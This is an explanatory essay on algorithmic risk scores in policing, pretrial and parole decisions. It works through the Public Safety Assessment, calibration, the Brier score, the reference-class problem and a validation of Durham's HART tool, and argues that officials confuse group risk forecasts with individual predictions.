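# Forecasting risk and predicting behaviour: why officials may give algorithmic risk scores too much weight

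## How a risk score is made and how it reaches an official

Risk assessment tools are statistical instruments that police, courts, prisons and welfare agencies use to estimate how likely a harmful outcome is, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or an assault by a partner. American parole boards were already using such estimates in the 1920s, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (Berk, 2021). *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) reports that there are now more than 200 instruments for violence alone, and that agencies typically require their staff to use one. The tools produce a risk forecast, which is an estimate based on how often the outcome followed in similar past cases. The official who reads it has to decide about one person, and may give the number too much weight. Without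 knowing where the number comes from, it is hard to judge whether officials do so.

### From an arrest to a court order

Daniel is a hypothetical 22-year-old whom police in a California county have just arrested for shoplifting. He has an open charge from the spring and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He has never served a sentence. The local court uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a checklist of nine factors for decisions about people awaiting trial.

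To build a risk-scoring tool, developers collect the records of past defendants, noting what each file showed at the time of arrest and what happened after release. Errors in these records can affect the scores the tool later produces. According to Berk, for example, the charge on file may not match what the person did, police may overcharge to give prosecutors leverage in plea bargaining, and a birth date may be wrong because an officer asked for it instead of reading it off a licence. In Berk's view, bad data cause more of the inaccuracy and unfairness than the algorithms do.

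Next comes the statistical model, often a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a new arrest, each x is 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and the b's are the values that best fit the past cases. Raising e to the power of a factor's b gives its odds ratio. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, p / (1 − p). A Stanford Law School fact sheet on the PSA (2019) quotes an explanation that the checklist's points are based on these odds ratios, rounded to make scoring easier. Because the points are added rather than multiplied as odds ratios are, the total ranks people by risk but is not itself a probability.

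*Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a public guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the programme that supports courts using the tool, lists the points. In the count for a new arrest, Daniel's age adds two points, the open charge three, the conviction one and the missed court date one. The total of seven converts to a risk score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A separate count for missing court gives him a 4. A third count, for a violent arrest, is too low to trigger the tool's "violence flag".

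The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, prints "55% Likely Arrest Free" beside a new-arrest score of 5, which leaves a 45 percent chance of an arrest. The matrix combines the two scores and places Daniel at release Level 2, "Moderate", which means court-date notices, phone check-ins and any conditions specific to the case. Had he been 23, one year older, he would have had five points and a new-arrest score of 4, which would have placed him at Level 1, "Low", with no check-ins.

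Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the level and the word, neither of which the regression produces, to a local committee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others. It also warns that a court new to the PSA does not know its own success rates, and suggests starting with results from the places where the tool was developed and tested. Daniel's "55%" could therefore describe defendants in another county.

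The file then goes to a judge. Under the guide, the matrix applies only once the judge has decided on release, and even then the judge should weigh factors the checklist leaves out, such as the gravity of the charge, the victim's views, or the defendant's employment. The guide gives the example of someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge and will score very low. The judge can follow the matrix or depart from it, and a recorded departure is called an override.

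Nothing happens to Daniel until the order takes effect, and Berk stresses that harm and benefit begin only with such concrete actions. The last step is recording what happens afterwards. If Daniel is free, the records will show whether he was arrested again, which only roughly indicates whether he committed a new offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime depends partly on police resources. If the judge jails him, nobody will learn what he would have done if free. Researchers use these incomplete records to test the tool, and developers use them to revise it.

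### Places, checklists and machine learning

Other tools score places. They use the locations and dates of recorded crimes to produce a map or list of areas where police should expect more crime. In one common method, borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks, a burglary raises the estimated chance of another nearby, and the increase fades with distance and time. Police usually use these forecasts to decide where to send patrols, so no single person's liberty depends on the score as Daniel's does, though the people who live in those areas will meet more police. Tools that score places are the more common kind in Britain. Amnesty International UK, in *Automated Racism* (2025), found that at least 33 police forces had used predictive systems, and that 32 of those forces had used geographic ones.

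Tools also differ in how they turn facts into a number. The PSA is a checklist with fixed weights that are the same for everyone. A machine-learning model, such as a random forest, has no such list of points. A random forest grows several hundred decision trees, each built from a random sample of past cases, with a random subset of factors considered at each branch, and then takes a majority vote. It can pick up combinations that a checklist misses (a missed court date might matter more at 19 than at 40, for example), but nobody can redo the calculation by hand.

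Most tools in use are of the older, simpler kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed pretrial, sentencing and parole tools and could identify only one that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, add one that Durham police in England used to run. They also class COMPAS, a much-disputed American tool, as machine learning, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions that suggest it uses a plain linear formula. The company behind it has published little that would settle the matter. Researchers also disagree about whether the newer methods forecast better. Berk finds them clearly superior where the relationships in the data are complicated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed, possibly because a criminal record offers only a handful of facts to work with.

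Other instruments involve hardly any calculation. In structured professional judgement, an assessor works through a set list of factors and then picks a category such as "medium". *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on one such tool, cautions against reading these categories as probabilities.

### One hundred invented cases

Suppose a court releases 100 people, and a tool has given each of them one of three chances of a new arrest.

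| Stated chance of a new arrest | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 30 percent | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 45 percent | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Everyone | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The base rate, or the share of the whole group with the outcome, is 25 percent. The tool is perfectly calibrated here because the stated chance in every row matches how often the outcome occurred.

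Someone has to choose the threshold for a risk label. At a threshold of 45 percent, 20 people are labelled "high risk". Nine of them are arrested again, and the other 11, who are not, are false positives. Another 16 people fall below the threshold but are arrested again, which makes them false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent reduces the false negatives to four but raises the false positives to 39. The choice between these thresholds cannot be settled by statistics. What counts as high risk depends on the setting and on the resources for supervision, as *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* notes. The Calaveras matrix labels Daniel's 45 percent "moderate", but another committee could label it "high" from the same data.

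The 11 false positives make up 55 percent of the people labelled high risk, but only 15 percent of the people who had no new arrest. Simple accuracy also misleads. With the higher threshold, the tool classifies 73 of the 100 people correctly, but calling nobody high risk would get 75 right.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well the tool ranks people. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. The AUC for the table is about 0.69. A tool can be poorly calibrated without ranking people any worse. If the tool had stated 20, 50 and 80 percent for the same three groups, the ranking and the AUC would be the same, but every stated chance would be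 far too high.

When an outcome is rare, its low base rate makes a positive result less reliable than most people expect. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard medical example of a breast scan that catches 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of women have cancer, scanning 1,000 women produces eight true alarms and 99 false ones, so a woman with a positive scan has only about a 7 percent chance of having the disease. Physicians often get this wrong too. The same arithmetic applies to a tool that looks for a rare kind of violence.

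### Why agencies use the tools

Without a tool, officials rely on their own judgement, which is inconsistent. Researchers have found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration courts that assign cases at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's risk estimates. Judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with an estimated risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people, but they drew the additional defendants from the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In simulations, jailing defendants according to the algorithm's ranking could have reduced either crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

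*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It pooled 31 studies that tested tools directly against unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the advantage held after the researchers allowed for weak study designs. Earlier reviews had reached the same conclusion, but a survey of them by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found it poorly supported, because none of the reviews compared tools and unstructured judgement directly and 89 percent of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Kent and colleagues cite the 2025 meta-analysis in arguing that an imperfect tool is often better than none.

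Not everyone accepts the general claim. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* calls it an oversimplification, and notes that the proportion of false positives discredited psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) judge the evidence for using such tools routinely to be limited. Comparing a tool with a person also leaves out what happens in practice, where the person sees the tool's output and then decides. Even an accurate score does not help if the judge ignores it, and it can do harm if the judge stops looking at anything else.

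### Agreement, reliance and over-weighting

Two hypothetical judges each decide 100 cases and write down their own view before seeing the tool's recommendation. The first judge's view matches the recommendation in 80 cases, and she switches to the recommendation in 15 of the other 20. The second judge's view matches in 95 cases, and he keeps his own view in the other five. The court's records would show that both judges' final decisions matched the recommendation in 95 cases, even though the tool changed 15 of her decisions and none of his.

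Agreement is the 95. Reliance is the switching, and it can only show up where the official and the tool start out apart. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition:

reliance = Pr(final decision = tool's recommendation | tool's recommendation ≠ official's own view)

By this measure the first judge's reliance is 75 percent and the second's is zero. Ordinary records seldom include the official's first view, so someone reading them usually cannot tell these two judges apart.

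The first judge may have been right to switch, so her switching alone doesn't show that she gave the score too much weight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. That definition works for a quiz with an answer key but works badly for a forecast, because a 45 percent chance is neither correct nor incorrect about Daniel, whatever he goes on to do. Guo and colleagues instead compare people's decisions with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. If such a person would have switched in only eight of the 20 disputed cases, the judge who switched in 15 over-relies. If she switched in eight cases but picked the wrong eight, she would still do badly, and Guo and colleagues count that loss separately.

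Officials can give a risk score too much weight or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and neglect other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

When the official gives a number instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice. A judge who first puts Daniel's chance of a new arrest at 20 percent, sees the tool's 45 percent and settles on 40 percent has moved 20 of the 25 percentage points, a weight of 0.8. Whether that is too much depends on how good the tool is and what information it adds. Five of the seven points in Daniel's score come from the open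 charge, the conviction and the missed court date, which the judge has already read about in the file. If the judge took these into account in the first estimate, treating the score as new evidence counts them twice.

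## Forecasting a risk and predicting what a person will do

The Calaveras matrix gives Daniel a 45 percent chance of a new arrest. This is a risk forecast, based on the fact that about 45 of every 100 past defendants with his score had a new arrest. A judge could also read it as an individual prediction that police will arrest Daniel again. That prediction goes well beyond the forecast, and it is more likely to be wrong than right, since about 55 of every 100 such defendants had no new arrest. Even a person labelled "moderate" or "high" risk can be more likely than not to have no new arrest.

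Confusing a forecast of risk with a prediction of what a person will do is one way officials may give a score too much weight. An official who reads a 45 percent risk as "he will" gives the score more weight than its accuracy can justify, even if the tool is perfectly calibrated. But the distinction needs some defence first, because people in the field use "forecast" and "predict" loosely, and because some psychologists have denied that the frequency of an outcome in a group means much for any one member.

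### How different fields use the words

Earthquake scientists distinguish most sharply between prediction and forecasting. For them, a prediction is a claim that an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given period, while a forecast gives the probability of one. No method of making such predictions is generally accepted, but forecasts are routine, and engineers rely on them when writing building codes.

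Weather forecasts also give probabilities, which people often misunderstand. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) says the standard meaning of "a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is that rain follows in three out of ten cases when the weather is like today's. He describes a survey in which Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase meant. Some thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin thought 30 of every 100 clouds would be black, and several people in Amsterdam thought the figure was the amount of rain. Many admitted they could not explain it.

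Forensic psychologists sometimes distinguish forecasting a risk from predicting what a person will do. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, an article on a checklist for violent offenders, describes such instruments as offering a probability model instead of predicting one of two outcomes. Policing has no settled convention for using the two words. Babuta and Oswald (2019), in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, cite a 2013 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whose title uses both: *Predictive Policing: The Role of Crime Forecasting in Law Enforcement Operations*. Berk uses "forecast" and "prediction" interchangeably.

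To complicate things further, some "forecasting" tools produce no probability at all. Durham police's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) used what Babuta and Oswald call random forest forecasting, and what an officer got from it was a class: low, moderate or high risk. Berk defends outputs of this kind. Officials have to choose between actions, such as detaining someone or letting them go, so in his view the assessment should end in a category too. In a random forest's majority vote, 51 percent of the trees are enough to put a person in a class. That figure is a share of trees, and nobody should read it as a 51 percent chance of an offence. (The same forest can supply estimated proportions instead, if its users want them.)

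Developers can also instruct the algorithm to treat a missed offender as a worse error than a false alarm, and Kent and colleagues report that HART's developers did so. The resulting forest places people in the top class at lower levels of risk than it otherwise would. "High" therefore need not mean "more likely than not", and the label depends on a judgement the officer never sees about how much worse one error is than the other.

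### How outcomes can test a forecast

If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and it rains, the rain doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed for rain on three such days in ten. A dry day wouldn't have confirmed it either. But a flat prediction of dry weather is wrong if it rains at all. Daniel's 45 percent is like the 30 percent forecast, so neither a new arrest nor a year without one would show that it was wrong.

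A series of forecasts can be shown to be wrong, however. If the chance of rain is 30 percent on each of ten days, and rain on one day has no bearing on the next, rain will fall on five or more of them about 15 percent of the time. Five wet days are therefore weak evidence that a 30 percent forecast was wrong. But rain on 50 or more days out of 100 would happen only about once in 45,000 tries if the true chance were 30 percent, so it would be sensible to conclude that the chance was higher. Detecting small errors takes many more cases. Over 100 days, rain on about 21 to 39 percent of them fits a 30 percent forecast reasonably well. Over 1,000 days, the range narrows to roughly 27 to 33 percent. A police force that has followed up only 100 people with the same score cannot tell a true rate of 30 percent from one of 35 percent.

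Matching the overall frequency is also a weak test. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces 50 percent every evening is calibrated but useless. A forecaster with a crystal ball, who says 0 or 100 percent and is always right, is also calibrated. To tell them apart, Dawid would check calibration within subsets of days, chosen using only what the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. The 50 percent forecaster fails on the odd-numbered days, because it rained on all of them.

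The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures both calibration and this ability to tell cases apart. For each case, take the stated probability p and subtract the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all N cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. In Dawid's alternating climate the crystal ball scores 0 and the constant 50 percent scores 0.25. A single case reveals little, since a 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and a good forecaster will collect plenty of both. Over a whole group things are clearer. If the event happens to a fraction f of the group, and the forecaster states p for everyone in it, the average is

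f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The term f(1 − f) stays the same whatever the forecaster states. The term (p − f)² is zero only when p equals f, so overstating or understating a risk always worsens the expected score.

The 100 invented defendants from the earlier example, 25 of whom had a new arrest, show what this means in practice.

| What the forecaster states | Brier score |
|---|---|
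| 10, 30 and 45 percent for the three groups | 0.170 |
| 25 percent for everyone | 0.188 |
| 20, 50 and 80 percent for the three groups | 0.214 |
| "No new arrest" for everyone | 0.250 |
| "New arrest" for the riskiest 20, "no new arrest" for the rest | 0.270 |

The exaggerated figures of 20, 50 and 80 percent leave the AUC unchanged, but they score worse than a forecast of 25 percent for everybody. Predictions that treat the riskiest group as certain to have a new arrest score worst, and an official who reads "high risk" as "will have a new arrest" is making that prediction.

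Researchers rarely check stated probabilities in this way. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies of people discharged from forensic hospitals, found that 41 of the studies reported only the AUC, which cannot show whether the probabilities are exaggerated.

### Choosing the comparison group

Even if the 45 percent figure is well tested, it is the rate for a group, and Daniel belongs to many groups. These include people with a new-arrest score of 5, 22-year-old men in his county, people accused of shoplifting there, and people who missed a court date last year. Each group may have its own rate of new arrests, and none is the single correct rate for him. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

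Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student who is about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from the share of his other exams that he failed, or from the share of other students who failed statistics. Both estimates are sensible, but they will usually differ because they draw on different information. They can be combined, but the method relies on advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out. Adding more facts about Karl does not settle the matter either, because each one shrinks the group of people who match him, until he is the only one left and there is no frequency to calculate. Dawid sees little evidence that the rates would converge on a true value as facts are added.

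A poorly chosen comparison group can make a risk estimate badly wrong. In *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) tested a newer version of the violence checklist in Alberta, on people whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The checklist ranked them well but substantially overestimated how many would be violent, presumably because they differed from the people whose records were used to calculate the percentages. A clinician could not have detected this from a single patient's score. Daniel's "55% Likely Arrest Free" could be wrong for the same reason if it comes from another county.

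"Daniel's own risk" can mean two things, which Imrey and Dawid (2015) distinguish in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. An "individualized" risk is the rate among people who share his recorded features, so it is the same for all of them. An "individual" risk would belong to him alone and reflect everything that makes him different from the others. Risk tools supply only individualized risks. Imrey and Dawid trace much of the confusion to convenient phrases like "her risk", which make a number calculated from other people sound like a fact about the offender.

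Dawid reviews the main theories of probability, looking for an account of truly individual risk, and finds none of them satisfactory. He tentatively suggests that a probability for one person expresses the odds at which a well-informed assessor would bet. Other people have reason to trust those odds if the assessor's earlier ones have matched what happened. He also gives a mathematical reason why such probabilities are not just a matter of taste. If two forecasters use the same information, and both stay calibrated in every subset that the information can pick out, their probabilities must converge as the number of cases grows. This result holds only in the long run and does not determine the probability for any single person. Dawid says that there is no objective individual risk against which someone could check the forecast.

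Forecasts still have meaning despite the comparison-group problem, but "45 percent" is incomplete until someone states the group, the outcome and the period. Defining the group in more detail could give sharper forecasts, while using a few simple characteristics makes forecasts easier to check. Dawid thinks that courts might reasonably prefer forecasts that are easier to check, and that a statute could list the characteristics that count, leaving a defendant to argue on appeal that something relevant was missing.

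### The dispute over "margins of error"

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) wrote in *Authors' reply* that risk tools feed into life-and-death decisions, so it matters how precisely they estimate an individual's risk. They had already examined this precision in a paper that year, using as their main example the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), the checklist whose later version Wirove and colleagues tested. The VRAG's original sample of 618 offenders falls into nine categories by score. In category 5, 41 of 116 people, or 35 percent, were violent again. Hart and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 44 percent for the group and 3 to 91 percent for an individual member. They called the individual-level results "virtually meaningless".

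Imrey and Dawid reconstruct how they arrived at these figures. Both intervals come from a formula that Wilson published in 1927 for estimating a proportion from a sample:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people in the sample, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p at 0.35 and n at 116, the interval is 27 to 44 percent. To get an interval for one person, Hart and colleagues left p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

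Imrey and Dawid judge that the resulting numbers are not confidence intervals. In a sample of one, the proportion who reoffended can only be 0 or 100 percent, so it cannot be 35 percent. The formula is also an approximation that is inaccurate for tiny samples. With one case and a true risk of 20 percent, the 95 percent interval would contain the true risk only 80 percent of the time. The most serious problem is that n measures how much data there is about the group, so reducing it makes the estimate of the group's rate less precise but does not turn it into an estimate of anything else.

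A card game that Hart and colleagues used as an illustration makes the mistake easier to see. The player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75 percent. For a single deal, they reported an interval of 12 to 99 percent and concluded that the player cannot be confident of winning. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the interval. As Dawid points out, the player of a single deal either wins or loses. The 75 percent chance is known exactly, but the player should still be unsure of winning because the dealer wins one deal in four.

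Imrey and Dawid use two imaginary populations to show that no formula can supply the individual interval. In one, every person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and 40 percent are certain not to. For two people drawn at random from either population, the chance is 36 percent that both reoffend, 48 percent that exactly one does, and 16 percent that neither does. The probabilities for the two populations match however many people are drawn, as long as each person has only one yes-or-no outcome, as in the VRAG data. A doctor can estimate one patient's own rate of migraines because the patient has many of them, but a researcher could not repeatedly release the same man to count his assaults.

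This argument discredits the interval of 3 to 91 percent, but it also creates a problem for defenders of the tools, because the 35 percent could be an average over people whose risks differ widely, and the data cannot show whether it is.

Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that group figures are still useful. He represents the VRAG sample as nine jars of pennies, in which coins from the Denver mint stand for the violent offenders. Two sisters bet on single coins with a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin is from Denver. Jar 4 has produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, so one sister values the ticket at 17 cents. She can't say which mint the next coin will come from, but she would be foolish to bet as if she knew nothing about the jar. The other sister has heard that the share of Denver pennies rises steadily from jar to jar, so she would pay a little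 more based on the same draws. Mossman argues that people assess risks mostly to decide how to act when they cannot predict, and that the original mistake was to suppose they do it in order to predict.

The statisticians have the stronger argument. The critics are still right that nobody can be confident whether a particular person in category 5 will be violent, but "35 percent" already conveys that. Group rates are also subject to ordinary sampling error. All nine people in the VRAG's top category were violent again, but with so few people the interval for the group's rate runs from 70 to 100 percent. More data would narrow the interval. If 13,000 of 100,000 people reoffended, it would run only from 12.8 to 13.2 percent. Imrey and Dawid also do not rebut several complaints unrelated to individual intervals: tools become outdated, they may fit a new population badly, they can build discrimination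 into a formula, and two of them can classify the same person differently with no objective reason to prefer either.

The discredited claim has persisted in policy advice. Four years after the rebuttal, Babuta and Oswald told a British review of police algorithms that the uncertainty around any single person's probability is "very large" and that every individual prediction has its own margin of error. A police officer who believed this might reject a sound forecast because of it.

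### When a risk is high enough to act on

People often act on a risk without predicting that the outcome will happen. Imrey and Dawid give the example of a 50 percent risk of attempted murder within the next week. Nobody could say whether the attempt would happen, but the authorities would at least consider stepping in. The probability that justifies action depends on the burden the action imposes and the harm it would avoid.

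Let p be the probability of the outcome and C the cost of acting. Let H be the harm that acting avoids in a case where the outcome would otherwise have happened. The cost falls on every case and the benefit arises only in a fraction p of them, so the expected gain from acting is pH − C. That is greater than zero when

p > C / H

Suppose a man has a 34 percent chance of seriously assaulting his partner within a year, and count the harm of an assault as 100 units. A welfare visit imposes a burden of 4 units in staff time and intrusion. If visits prevent one in five of the assaults that would otherwise happen, H is 20. The threshold is 4/20, or 20 percent, so the visit is worth making. Detaining the man would certainly prevent the assault, so H is 100, but its burden in lost liberty, work and family life is 60 units. The threshold for detention is 60 percent, well above his 34 percent risk,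 so detention is not justified. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, especially about how to value a year's liberty. With any plausible values, though, a visit is justified at a much lower probability than detention.

Kent and colleagues reach a similar view without algebra. They suggest that a large number of false positives may be acceptable in a tool used to direct extra protection to people at risk of domestic abuse, but unacceptable in one used to decide who stays in custody before trial. They add that false positives do harm even in protective work, because they take specialists away from people who need them. This harm raises C in the formula.

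A risk label doesn't show how the people who set the cut-off weighed the burden of acting against the harm it might prevent. A cut-off that suits welfare visits is far too low for detention, and an official who sees only "high risk" cannot tell which action the cut-off was meant for. If another agency uses the label, or a label meant for decisions about support is used to decide bail, officials may apply the original threshold without realising it.

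The rule is open to challenge where the state uses force, because it adds up harms and benefits across different people. Jorgensen (2021) objects to this in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, arguing that a general gain in safety does not compensate the particular person who loses protection against the state. She also holds that the more an intervention harms someone, the more stable the evidence for it must be, meaning that new facts should be unlikely to bring the probability back below the threshold. A score of 65 percent from a short checklist would pass the detention threshold in the example, but a single interview might lower it to 40 percent. It therefore seems safer to treat the rule as a minimum requirement for coercive measures, so that a probability below the threshold rules out detention but one above it is not enough to justify it.

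### The word "predictive" and two objections

In June 2026 Kent and colleagues warned that the word "predictive" is misleading because it suggests that a tool can determine what someone will do. They argue that officials who mistake a group average for an individual prediction may rely too much on the score and neglect their own judgement or the circumstances of the case. They want frontline officers to be trained to read the output as a probability based on groups. The warning is the considered judgement of a working group of academics and police. They cite no experiment in which renaming a tool changed anyone's decision, although other researchers have run experiments on labels and numbers.

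Another of their examples suggests that dropping the word may not be enough. DASH, a questionnaire that British police use in domestic abuse cases, was meant to structure a conversation with the victim, and it yields no probability. But police use its gradings to decide which victims get coordinated help from several agencies, and victims graded "standard" or "medium" typically get little or no specialist follow-up. Officers end up using DASH much as they would use a predictive tool, though its designers never presented it as one.

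The word "prediction" can refer to a probabilistic statement, so an agency that writes "we predict a 34 percent chance" has done nothing wrong. *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, a letter replying to Hart, Michie and Cooke, notes that even they acknowledged this usage. But "he will reoffend" is false for a man at 34 percent, or for Daniel at 45, even if it is read as short for "he will probably reoffend" on the grounds that every sensible prediction leaves room for error. "Probably" means more than 50 percent, and an official who believes that either man will probably reoffend may detain someone whom the forecast gave no reason to detain.

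The objection is stronger at the extremes, where rounding 98 percent up to "will" loses very little. Imrey and Dawid observe that outcomes can be predicted accurately only if the underlying risks are close to 0 or 100 percent and the assessor can tell who is at which end. Neither condition holds when 45 percent of the people in a tool's riskiest group are arrested again, as in the invented example.

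A different objection is that human judgement rests on generalisations too. A judge who expects Daniel to return to court because he has a steady job is drawing on what other defendants with steady jobs have done. If evidence about groups can't support conclusions about individuals, the judge's prediction is no better supported than the checklist's. This objection is largely right. Imrey and Dawid themselves argue that anyone who insists on tight margins around a truly individual risk would have to give up every form of risk assessment. Jorgensen likewise thinks statistics can be compatible with the right to be treated as an individual, which on her account forbids placing extra burdens on people because of features they cannot control. Daniel cannot control his age, which alone moved him from "Low" to "Moderate".

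Judges are therefore forecasting too, but they usually don't record a number, so nobody can calculate their Brier score. They do have one advantage, because they can consider facts that no checklist covers, such as a physical incapacity (Imrey and Dawid) or being targeted by a gang (Kent and colleagues). Facts like these can change a forecast a lot, in effect by putting the person in a different comparison group, but they seldom make the outcome certain.

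Courts sometimes refuse to judge a person from other people's cases. Jorgensen describes the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. Prosecutors estimated the total amount from average seizures at the same airport, and an appeals court sent the case back because those figures concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. The court could reasonably demand better evidence, since the trips had already happened and someone might have known how much he carried. No one can have such evidence of an offence that has not happened, so a judge deciding whether to release Daniel can rely only on his past and other people's records.

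## What validation studies say a "high risk" label is worth

Judging whether officials give a label too much weight requires knowing how much weight it deserves. Validation studies help by running a finished tool on past cases and comparing its forecasts with the recorded outcomes. Most publish too little data for readers to work out what "high risk" meant in practice. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) is an exception. It includes the full table of forecasts and outcomes for HART, the random forest model that Durham police used. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, wrote the study as a master's thesis at Cambridge.

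### How HART chose a label

Durham built HART for custody officers, who decide what happens to a suspect after an arrest. It was mainly meant to help them choose suspects for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that people could complete to avoid prosecution. Suspects with a "moderate" forecast were eligible, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). Those with a "high" forecast were not, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by the campaign group Fair Trials. Someone wrongly given a "high" forecast could therefore lose the chance to avoid prosecution.

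Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist, developed the tool with the force from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors. Most described the suspect's criminal record, and the others included age, gender, the number of intelligence reports the police held (whatever they said) and postcode, which could feed the results of past policing back into the forecasts. Each of 509 decision trees voted for one of three labels covering the next two years:

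- High: a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence.
- Moderate: a new offence, but no serious one.
- Low: no new offence.

HART gave each suspect the label with the most votes. An "offence" here means an arrest. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had labelled low risk and who were then counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them after the new arrest, and a court acquitted the third.

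The developers treated labelling a future serious offender "low" as the worst error, so the forest labelled more cases "high" than were followed by a serious offence. In the test data, it labelled 18.5 percent of cases "high", but only 11.9 percent were followed by a serious offence.

### The 2013 test

Urwin ran the finished forest on all 14,882 custody events from 2013 and followed each one for 24 months. Oswald and colleagues call this an independent validation. The data had not been used to build the model, but Urwin worked for the force and Barnes supervised the thesis.

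The table gives each combination of forecast and outcome as a percentage of all custody events. Some rows and columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| Low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |
| All forecasts | 11.86 | 48.35 | 39.79 | 100 |

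HART's forecast matched the outcome in 62.8 percent of cases (6.26 + 32.53 + 24.02). Forecasting "moderate" every time would have been right in 48.4 percent.

The first row matters more to an officer looking at a "high" label. A serious offence followed 33.8 percent of "high" forecasts (6.26 of every 18.49). This is almost three times the base rate of 11.9 percent, so the label was informative, but it was still wrong about two times in three. The most common outcome after "high" forecasts was a lesser offence (54 percent), and no new offence followed 12 percent of them.

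The "high risk" label also missed many of the people it was meant to find. Of the roughly 1,765 cases with a serious offence, HART had labelled 931 high, about 726 moderate and 108 low. The moderate group, which Durham considered suitable for Checkpoint, therefore contained 41 percent of the serious cases.

These results were well below the developers' estimates from when they built the model. Overall accuracy fell from 68.5 to 62.8 percent. The share of "high" forecasts that proved right fell from 48.5 to 33.8 percent, and the share of serious cases that HART labelled high fell from 72.6 to 52.8 percent. Urwin notes that some decline is normal when a model is used on new data, and that a similar American tool for people on probation declined even more. She also suggests that offending had changed, since recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham.

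The rate of serious offending was slightly higher in the test (11.9 percent) than in the original data (11.2 percent), but this cannot be the explanation, because a higher base rate should make "high" forecasts right more often. The original estimates may have been too generous. They came from cases held back when each tree was built, but each record was a custody event, not a person, so a held-back case could involve someone whose other arrests had helped build the same tree.

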